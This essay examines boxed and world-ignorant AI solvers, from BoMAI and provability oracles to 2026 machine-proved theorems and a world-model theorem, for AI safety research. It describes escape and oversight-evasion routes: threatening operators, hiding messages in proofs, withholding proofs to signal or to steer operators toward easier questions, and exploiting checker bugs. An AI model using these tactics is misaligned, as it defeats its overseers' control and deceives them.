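BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of *m* such exchanges. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and all the remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the reward in the current episode *i*,

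$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}.$$

The solver cannot affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards are final, so taking over the power grid would gain it nothing.

BoMAI has to learn how its environment works. It begins with a huge collection of possible models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. In most episodes it plans with the single most probable model. In the rest, a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from the results. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely such an episode is. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

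$$\liminf_{i \to \infty}\,\big(V_i^{B} - V_i^{h}\big) \ge 0,$$

where the two terms are the expected rewards of BoMAI and of the mentor in episode *i*. In the long run, BoMAI does at least as well as the mentor at whatever the operator rewards. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it would do far better.

The safety proof has to deal with an ambiguity about whether the reward is the number that the operator enters or the number that the computer stores. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the data perfectly. But if BoMAI adopted the second one, it might trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that later changes the stored number.

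Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that use a lot of memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets a prior probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. While the door is shut, an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen and catch up between episodes, when memory is free. A model in which the current rewards depend on later events outside has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more cells. With β = 0.01, ten extra cells make a model 10^20 times less probable at the start. The theorem is

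$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\exists\, i_0\ \forall\, i > i_0:\ \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big) = 1,$$

where ν̂^(*i*) is the model that BoMAI plans with in episode *i*. A model is benign if its rewards do not depend on any outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. With a severe enough penalty, then, BoMAI will probably settle on benign models at some point and keep to them.

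This rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. To guarantee that, BoMAI has to consider something like the set of all computable worlds, and simulate the entire real world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues therefore call it "wildly intractable". They compare it to minimax, the idealised method for playing games perfectly, which came long before AlphaZero.

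The other assumption is that any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. Among programs that scored above the median there, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but that idea is much weaker than the claim the proof needs.

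The theorem gives no guarantee before episode *i*₀. Cohen and colleagues expect, based on an informal argument, that BoMAI will learn very early that opening the door ends the rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. They also admit that BoMAI's answers would be convincing but not necessarily correct, and that it might threaten the operator to get a higher reward. They think such a threat would not be very credible, because the operator could go home and do nothing.

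BoMAI learns about its operator, and Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced version would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. Its safety comes from having no motive to affect that world, rather than from ignorance. A solver of formal problems can have both protections, because the checker can finalize the score before anyone reads the answer. Even if the solver worked out that people exist, it would then gain nothing by influencing them, as long as the outside world could not help it during the search. More computers could help with a hard problem, however, and BoMAI's sealed room keeps it from reaching them.

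### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives a version of an old thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and kills everyone in the process. The idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum. The thought experiment illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that intelligent systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources.

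Yudkowsky considered two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI wants to help people and works on the hypothesis because somebody asked. He thought a catastrophe unlikely in this case, since an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would notice that the person didn't want that. In the second, the designers make the proof the AI's only goal. He called this "sheer gibbering stupidity" because the goal then loses its context, namely that somebody has to be there to receive the proof and that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people.

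*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a LessWrong reference page, warns about purely mathematical goals in general, even those with no apparent effect on the real world. A solver without a world model has this kind of goal, with no information about who wants the answer or why.

But the AI in this story has to know that its search is a physical process that would go faster on more hardware, that planets contain the material for hardware, and that one of its outputs would start the construction. If people might stop it, it has to know that too. None of this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, which hold whatever the physical world is like. The thought experiment is a good objection to the idea that a harmless goal makes a powerful AI safe, but it is a weak objection to the argument from ignorance because it assumes the AI has the dangerous knowledge.

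A solver without knowledge of the world could still acquire too many resources if its designers made resources part of the task. Suppose they add a command that rents more machines. The solver can learn that it solves problems more often after using this command, without knowing what a machine is, and it will then use the command as often as it can. The obvious remedy is to fix the budget in advance and leave the command out.

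A fixed budget also helps with impossible problems. Yudkowsky observed that a system has no further reason to exist once it reaches a goal that stays achieved forever. Finding a proof is such a goal, but if no proof exists, the search would go on indefinitely without a budget or some other limit.

### Dmytry's universe

The LessWrong user Dmytry attacked the argument from another direction, by imagining that our universe is the AI. It runs on fairly simple rules and, after a very long time, contains intelligent beings. A "god" then begins to send them problems in a logical form they can understand, and flashes a green blob in the sky whenever they solve one. People would certainly work on the problems, and from the outside the universe would look like a machine that enjoys solving them.

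The people inside would try to find out who was sending the problems and how to get out, perhaps by slipping something into a solution, even though nobody had given them any goals concerning the outside. Dmytry pointed out that many human societies have organised themselves around reaching heaven without any sign that it exists. A boxed AI might likewise speculate about an outside world and want to enter it, even with no data suggesting one exists.

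The people in this story represent *inner optimisers*, search processes with their own objectives that arise inside a system produced by training or search. The analogy is a good warning against judging what happens inside a system by the task it performs. It also shows that a lack of real-world data doesn't logically rule out objectives that concern the real world.

It is less convincing as a prediction about real solvers. A program that simulates a universe may be short, but it takes an enormous number of steps to produce anyone who can do mathematics, and Dmytry acknowledged that our universe is computationally inefficient. In universal search, each extra bit of length only doubles the time needed to find a program. A program that attacks the problem directly could therefore be 100 bits longer than the one that simulates a universe and still be found first, if the simulation took more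 than about 10^30 times as many steps. Much smaller inner optimisers, such as a search routine within a neural network, are a more realistic concern.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument about systems that predict data. Such a system might give weight to the theory that intelligent beings in some other world are broadcasting the data. Those beings could imitate our world accurately for a while and then influence it with a few well-timed errors. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose which world to imitate and which place within it. A theory that specifies the same world and place without any beings is shorter, so the system should give it more weight. They also note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct.

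An inner optimiser that aimed to escape would still need to know how. Hiding something in a solution works only if the optimiser can guess how the reader will react. The people in Dmytry's story have a good chance of guessing correctly because they have spent their lives among other minds and physical objects. A process that has only ever dealt with proof steps would have no basis for such a guess.

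### Harm without a plan

A system can cause harm without planning to, as bacteria do when they kill people. In the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a commenter illustrated this with a hypothetical "0-optimizer", a program that only tries to fill computer memory with zeros and has no information about anything except memory. After filling its own memory, it finds by chance a security flaw that lets it write to other parts of the machine. It then happens to use the network connection and finds a way to get replies full of zeros, which in practice floods other computers with traffic. After a few more steps, it generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth.

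The commenter conceded that the story takes a lot of luck, but thought people underestimate how lucky a powerful optimiser can be. After all, evolution is also a simple process, and it produced humans.

How much luck a program needs to find a harmful sequence of actions depends on whether each step is rewarded separately. Suppose the sequence has ten steps, with 100 options at each. A program can find it in at most about 1,000 attempts if every correct step brings a visible improvement, but there are 10^20 possibilities to try if only the complete sequence is rewarded. In the commenter's account, the 0-optimizer gets more zeros at every stage. But a theorem prover that accidentally gets halfway out of its computer is no closer to a proof, so nothing steers it toward repeating what it did.

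Smaller accidents are much more likely. The same commenter recalled a program that had learned to win a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran out. It had no information about the other programs and had only found that the behaviour worked. A solver that shares a machine with its checker could similarly learn to exploit faults in the checker, which is a good reason to run the two separately.

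Selection can also work through people. Another commenter suggested that oracles whose answers happen to make their owners keep them running will survive while others disappear, even if none has any concept of survival. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the camera features they like into the next model, which nobody worries about. The reply was that cameras don't learn. This pressure is probably weak for a solver of formal problems, since its owners will mostly keep the version that solves the most problems, but the pressure doesn't require the solver to know anything.

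Deliberate misuse is a more ordinary danger, and ignorance gives no protection against it. Someone who wants to read other people's encrypted messages may need the two prime factors of a very large number. "Find the factors of this number" is a purely formal problem, and the solver cannot distinguish it from a textbook exercise. A system that understood why someone wanted the factors might refuse, but a solver without knowledge of the world cannot do this, so people have to decide which problems it receives.

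### How ignorance can end

Even if the designers give the solver no facts about the real world, it may pick some up while it works, most obviously from the problems themselves. Formal statements often contain names that people chose, and a problem about a wing or a molecule contains physical constants. The order of the problems also carries some information, especially if it depends on earlier answers.

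A solver that can read or rewrite its own code has a second source of information about the world. Code written by people contains comments, error messages and references to devices, and its structure reflects the hardware it was written for. Byrnes also mentions race conditions, faults in which a result depends on which of two operations finishes first. These can pass information about the physical computer to a program that should have none. The time a calculation takes and occasional memory errors could do the same. Developers also stop the system, inspect it and restart it with changes, and a solver that keeps its memory between runs might detect the pattern.

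Some of these clues reveal much more than others. A solver needs very little information to suspect that something exists outside, but much more to know what is there. To plan an escape or a deception, it would also have to know how its outputs affect the outside world. How much a powerful reasoner could infer from a few clues depends on the data, and people disagree about it. But a solver that only suspects an outside world would still have to learn much more before it could make the plans that the argument from ignorance is meant to exclude.

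Designers can close some of these routes by replacing meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, hiding the solver's code from it, and counting computing steps instead of measuring time. Byrnes hoped that formal methods could prove that information about the machine never reaches the model. A commenter who had worked for an advertising company was more doubtful about cleaning data. The company had removed enough personal details from its customer records to meet the legal standard for export from the EU, but later found that it could still narrow a customer's identity down to about three people on average.

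The most thorough precaution is to erase everything the solver has learned each time it finishes a problem, so that clues about the world can't accumulate. That would also erase what it had learned about solving problems, and much of the success of both OOPS and AlphaProof comes from what they learned on earlier problems.

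## A solver that only proves theorems

Nobody can guarantee that a solver will stay ignorant of the world, so its designers may also want to limit its output. Yudkowsky described an extreme version of this approach in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, then adds restrictions as Bob raises objections. In the final version, people choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. The solver passes a proof to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite, a powder that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the checker and the proof.

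Bob accepts that this system, a *provability oracle*, might actually work. He adds that it is now useless.

### From free answers to a single bit

Alice's first AI answers any question. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its designers can give it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to write down. An AI that acts in the world might also protect humanity from other dangerous AIs, while one that only answers questions can do much less. If the question-answering AI wrote the code for an AI that acts in the world, it would be just as useful as that AI, but no easier to build safely.

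Alice then moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link to Earth. The AI can no longer act physically, but it loses little usefulness because it can still send answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. So Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware, which makes it very hard for the AI to work out how its computations affect those waves. When Bob says that the AI could manipulate the people who read its answers, she also withholds all information about people. This makes the AI much less useful, since it cannot help with medicine or politics if it knows nothing about people or machines. Bob still worries about what it might deduce from its own code.

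Next, Alice limits each answer to a few bits, too few for a persuasive speech, and fixes its release time so that the delay cannot carry a message. Bob asks what anyone could do with so little. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of its trouble with AI. One bit is enough to answer that, but nobody can check the answer, and Bob thinks the AI might pick whichever policy favours a hostile AI in the future. Asking this also brings back the knowledge of the world that Alice had just removed.

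Only the last restriction, which limits the solver to theorems that a program can check, removes the need to trust the answer. It also rules out any question that nobody can state as a theorem, including the question about policies.

### How much the answers can carry

Each answer has two possible values, so *k* answers can form at most 2^*k* patterns and carry at most *k* bits. Twenty answers could pick out one message from about a million. The limit still holds if people choose each theorem after seeing the earlier answers.

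An honest checker lowers it further. The solver can turn a "yes" into a "no" by keeping a proof to itself, but it cannot get a "yes" for a theorem it has not proved. If it can prove at most *m* of the *k* theorems, then

$$\text{number of possible messages} \le 2^m \le 2^k.$$

If the solver is given ten theorems and can prove only three, it can choose among eight patterns of success and failure instead of 1,024. To send a message this way, it usually has to fail at problems it could have solved.

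People therefore learn very little from a "no". The theorem may be false, the axioms may not settle it, the proof may be too hard to find, or the solver may be withholding it. People can submit the negation as a separate theorem, and a "yes" to that would be reliable. If they get a "no" both times, they still don't know whether the theorem is true.

The calculation assumes that people see only the bit. If they also see when it arrives, and the solver can submit its proof at any second of the day, there are 86,400 possible times for a "yes", plus a "no". One answer can then carry log₂(86,401) bits, or more than 16, which is why Alice fixes the time. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists another precaution for oracles in general, resetting the system after every question so that it cannot spread a plan over many answers.

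### Trusting the checker

A proof checker can be reliable because its task is simple. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) attributes to the mathematician David Hilbert the definition of a proof as a list of formal statements *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement *A*ᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier entries, some *A*ⱼ and the statement "*A*ⱼ implies *A*ᵢ". A program can check each statement in turn without understanding why the proof works.

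Other mathematical software, such as the computer algebra systems that Sarma and Hay discuss, is less dependable. These systems calculate integrals and solve equations. One may give *x*^(*n*+1)/(*n*+1) as the integral of *x*^*n*. If the user then sets *n* = −1, the formula divides by zero, although the correct integral is ln *x*. Sarma and Hay think such flaws are not inherently risky when people use the software only for its intended purpose, but that a more general AI could exploit them to mislead its users. A theorem prover that accepts a computer algebra system's results without checking them will also accept its mistakes.

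In November 2026, proof checkers were used on the theorem that Alice suggests to Bob. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, said they had full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the statement was the one experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and that two independent tools found it identical to the theorem Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied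 only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes.

Some of their precautions would matter even more with a hostile solver. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of its kernel, the core that checks proofs, in several languages, and a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every version. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The testers ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof because the original Lean files might have contained malicious code. A provability oracle would need the same protection, because the one-bit limit no longer holds if a proof can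 run code on the checker's machine.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

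### When people read the proofs

Keeping the proof makes the output channel much wider. If the solver could choose between two equivalent wordings in every line, a proof of 17 million lines could carry 17 million bits, as much information as several novels. A program could remove some of this freedom by renaming the variables and putting the steps in a standard order, but the solver would still choose which proof to give.

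The danger depends on what the solver has learned. A solver with no exposure to human writing could do little with the extra bits, but a language model has learned how people argue and what they like to hear. Sarma and Hay repeat an earlier warning that an advanced oracle could guess each user's weaknesses and persuade people to give it power or freedom.

A proof can, in principle, give people ideas as well as show them that a theorem is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites *Scientific American*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by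 ChatGPT Pro. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, or roughly 156 if each group counts as one result. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them. The cause was a sign error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI revised 14 other texts. The share with formal proofs was still about 42% at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI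 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, who had logged the checks on the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had no Lean proof.

When OpenAI announced a smaller set of ten results in August, every step of all ten proofs had already passed in Lean, Quartz (2026) reported. Checking hundreds of results this way takes a great deal of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites a proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had formalised.

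Even a complete formal check may not cover the argument people read. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution, so the result probably stands, but the checker never tested the argument in the paper.

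Some of the October papers were hard to learn from. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his research, but he did not know whether anybody understood the proof.

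The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge said that a printed copy would be too long for any human to check, and that he was presenting it before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. At first, then, people learned little beyond the fact that the Riemann hypothesis is provable, which they could also have learned from a provability oracle. But the proof is still available to study, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft that explains its methods.

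### When the solver chooses the theorems

Near the end of the dialogue, Alice tries to make the oracle useful again by letting it suggest theorems. For example, it might show its users the form of a "tiling agent", an AI design that can build successors and trust them to keep its goals. Bob worries that if the solver can outline a framework for AI and prove something about it, the solver might hide a trick in the framework that later lets it take over.

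The checker offers much less protection here than before. Suppose the solver can prove any of a million theorems and picks one to present. That choice carries about 20 bits of information, and every option passes the check. Choosing the definitions gives the solver more freedom. A theorem might correctly state that every "safe" design keeps its goals, while the definition of "safe" omits the one case that matters. The checker would accept the proof, and readers would have to find the omission themselves.

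Some people who want AI to help with the theory of agents would accept this risk. One forum commenter argued that a conjecture is just a lemma whose theorem nobody knows yet, so a system good at finding lemmas might also learn to suggest conjectures and definitions. On this view, the suggestions need not be reliable, since people would use them as inspiration and writing down an AI design does not run it. That is a fair reply if the readers can recognise a bad idea, but Bob objects that a sufficiently clever solver could give them one they would not recognise.

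Models used to prove theorems may already be posing problems too. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October papers. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, because the questions were so specialised or ran against expert opinion. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

### What could still go wrong

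A forum user called PrimalShadow asked how an AI trained only to prove formal statements could be dangerous. PrimalShadow's own list began with bugs in the proof checker, which the solver might exploit instead of proving anything. If the checker wrongly accepts a proof, that is a failure, but it does harm only if somebody relies on the result, for instance because the theorem is about aircraft software.

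The list also included misuse, with breaking encryption as the example. Cutting the output to one bit does not prevent this. Someone who needs the factors of a large number could ask the oracle whether the number has a factor below some value, and use each answer to halve the range. For a 2,048-bit number, a common size, about a thousand answers would reveal the smaller prime factor. Models already do research in this area. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to discover cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results with its Astra model included work on lattice cryptography.

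One reply to PrimalShadow suggested that the solver might answer mathematical questions about quantum gravity or dark energy, and that the answers might make it easy to build a weapon that kills everyone. But mathematics alone cannot determine which theory describes our universe, and a weapon also needs engineering. For comparison, OpenAI claimed in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense, but many physicists consider the question of little relevance because the theory's predictions already match their measurements. The danger is greater if people put known laws of physics into the problem and ask for a device. Even then, a provability oracle would reveal only that such a device exists, unless its owners extracted the design through further questions.

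PrimalShadow also wondered whether the solver might manipulate its operator into asking easier questions. A provability oracle could do this by failing to prove hard theorems until people stopped asking about them. It could learn to do this by trial and error, without a model of people, if training rewarded it for its total number of successes. Rewarding it for each problem separately would remove most of the incentive.

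Another reply was that training a system to prove theorems might give it preferences about theorem-proving that extend to the real world. It might then try to get more computers, for example, using any leaked information about its hardware or users. PrimalShadow had noted that such a system needs no training on non-mathematical data, which should make this less likely.

The best provers of 2025 and 2026 did have such data. The experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems was a general-purpose language model with "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The same training system had also produced ChatGPT Agent. Claude is a general assistant, and AlphaProof's network learned from public code before it proved theorems. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial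 College London, calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created. Some reported solutions came entirely from the literature. In 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

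These models contain a lot of knowledge about the world, so they are weak evidence about the safety of a prover without that knowledge. They are more relevant to Bob's other claim, that the output would be useless.

### Safe but useless?

Alice says that the oracle could settle the Riemann hypothesis. Bob asks how that would save the world, and she replies that it could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob does not dispute this, but he says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove. He says that having the oracle from the start would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but their own field only a week or a month ahead, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

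Arbital's *Relevant limited AI*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, turns this complaint into an open problem. The challenge is to find a task that would make great progress towards preventing an AI catastrophe and that a limited AI could do. The AI has to be safer in at least one of three ways:

- its goal is exceptionally easy to specify exactly;
- it runs on a known algorithm and does not improve itself;
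- it has so few options that people can foresee them all, yet one of them is a solution that nobody would otherwise find.

The provability oracle may be safe enough, but nobody had proposed a way to save the world just by knowing which theorems are provable. Arbital also argues that humanity lacks the coordination to build only this kind of AI indefinitely.

One forum proposal tries to obtain a whole design through a series of one-bit answers. People write a specification for a machine and ask whether some design meets it and begins with a 1. If the answer is "yes", they keep the 1 and ask about the next digit. If it is "no", they ask the same question with a 0. A design of a million digits takes at most two million questions. The proposal also replaces the written proof with an interactive one, in which the checker asks the solver unpredictable questions. In principle, this works for any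 problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation took.

This answers the objection that a "yes" shows only that a solution exists, but it also undoes much of what the restriction achieved. Wherever both a 1 and a 0 can lead to an acceptable design, the solver can choose between them by withholding a proof, and it may make thousands of such choices by the end. Every possible result meets the specification, so safety now depends on whether the specification excludes all the harmful designs. Such a specification is difficult to write for anything that has to work in the real world.

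A single bit is better used to verify software. People write a program themselves, state what it must never do, and ask the oracle whether the program obeys. They do not need to read the proof, and the solver has no influence over the program. Sarma and Hay note that engineers already use theorem provers on critical software and on hardware, where mistakes are expensive, and suggest that mathematical oracles could help prove parts of an AI system correct. A cheap oracle could extend this to far more programs and make many computers harder to break into. Bob is therefore wrong to call the oracle useless in the ordinary sense of the word. But it would not meet Arbital's requirement, because it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

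The events of 2026 fit Bob's prediction fairly well so far. Mathematics advanced very quickly, with no obvious benefit for AI safety. If anything, the theorems became part of the competition between companies. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI said it spent millions of dollars running its model on the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. A researcher left Anthropic over safety concerns on the day the Navier–Stokes proof was published.

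However, a few months is a short time, and the companies mostly chose famous open problems rather than problems selected for their value to AI safety. Under Alice's rules, OpenAI's 4,000 problems would have produced at most 4,000 bits (500 bytes), and only about 156 of those bits would so far have been a "yes". Answers about pure mathematics would have helped mathematicians decide which conjectures to rely on. The same number of answers about operating systems and encryption software might have been more useful to everyone else.

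## When solving problems requires learning a world model

The best provers of 2025 and 2026 know about the world because their developers trained them on human text. A solver that started without that text might still have to learn how the world works to become good at solving problems, in which case it would be ignorant of the world only while it was weak.

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, and he rejected designs in which the parts of a robot pass descriptions of the world to one another. His robots, which he called "Creatures", had many parts running in parallel, each of which produced one activity and dealt directly with the world through sensing and acting. A series of these robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Jordanous (2020) describes the design as layers of reactive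 behaviour, inspired by evolution. The idea is that the world is its own best model, so a robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at the door.

Many later systems are *model-free*, meaning their designers train them by reward and give them no component for predicting the results of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a sufficiently capable and general agent must learn a world model anyway. How much this matters for an ignorant solver depends on what "world" means in the theorem.

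### Goals made of sub-goals

The theorem describes the environment as a *controlled Markov process*. This consists of a finite set of states, a set of at least two actions, and a probability for every possible transition. The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* is written

$$P_{ss'}(a).$$

These probabilities never change, and they depend only on the current state and the action. The agent can see which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

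A simple goal is a set of desired states or actions, together with a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, called sub-goals, which the agent must achieve in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal depth, *n*. If a sub-goal requires something to happen at the next step and it doesn't, the agent fails the whole sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that each have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer.

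The theorem doesn't require a perfect agent. It allows a failure rate δ, measured against the best possible agent, so that for every goal of depth at most *n*,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{success of the best possible agent}).$$

If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 45% of the time. The agent can have any internal workings and any training, as long as it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

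### Reading probabilities off choices

Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine every transition probability in the environment to within

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where the *P* with a hat is the estimate. This is Theorem 1 in the paper. The proof is a recipe for an outsider who can give the agent goals and watch what it does, but who cannot look inside it.

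Suppose the outsider wants to know how often pressing a button opens a hatch. The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals, both of which require raising a flag and then pressing the button ten times. The agent achieves the first goal if it raises a red flag and the hatch opens at most *k* times, and the second if it raises a blue flag and the hatch opens more than *k* times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, and the color of the flag shows which goal it chose. The outsider repeats the choice for each value of *k*.

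If the true probability is 0.3, the hatch opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. The best possible agent therefore raises the blue flag when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and the red flag when *k* is 3 or more. The outsider divides the switching point by the number of trials and gets 3/10, which here equals the true probability.

The switching point can give a less precise estimate when the agent is less reliable. With δ = 0.1, the agent may choose the worse goal only if that goal is at least 90% as likely as the better one, which never happens in this example, so the estimate is still 0.3. With δ = 0.5, it may choose wrongly at *k* = 2 or *k* = 3, and the estimate can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit how far the switching point can be from the average number of successes, which gives the theorem's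 bound.

Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for getting to the right state and taking the action, and one for the result. With the flag at the beginning, *N* trials make a goal of depth 2*N* + 1. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth *n* | Trials | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 |

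At depth 11 the agent may know little more than that the transition is neither certain nor impossible, but at depth 1,001 it has to know the probability quite precisely. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one reaches the same precision at depth 9,001, so even an agent with a poor success rate has to learn the model if its goals are long enough.

Rare events are an exception. A transition with probability 0.01 can have an error of about 0.015 at depth 101, so the agent may treat it as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals need only a sparse model that covers common transitions. (A person who switches the computer off once in ten thousand steps could easily be missing from it.)

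The bound is zero when a transition is certain or impossible, because then *P*(1 − *P*) = 0. If an action can never lead to some state, a goal that requires it to do so can't be achieved, so an agent with a failure rate below 1 never chooses that goal when the alternative is possible. Board games and proof checkers have fixed rules, so an agent that meets the conditions there must contain the rules exactly.

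### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals with a single sub-goal. Richens and colleagues therefore examined *myopic* agents, which consider only the immediate result of their next action. Their Theorem 2 shows that even a perfect myopic agent's choices are consistent with any individual transition probability having any value from 0 to 1.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any set of choices is perfect, whatever the probabilities are. In a more ordinary environment, a myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result. But it doesn't need to know whether that action works 90% of the time or only 2%, and without knowing that, it cannot compare a long course of action with a short one.

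This supports designs that judge a solver only by the immediate result of each answer. Theorem 2 shows that such a solver doesn't need a model of the longer-term effects of its answers, though it may still have learned one from its training data.

### How well the method works

Richens and colleagues tried out a simpler version of their recipe on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. These are some of the average errors:

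| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

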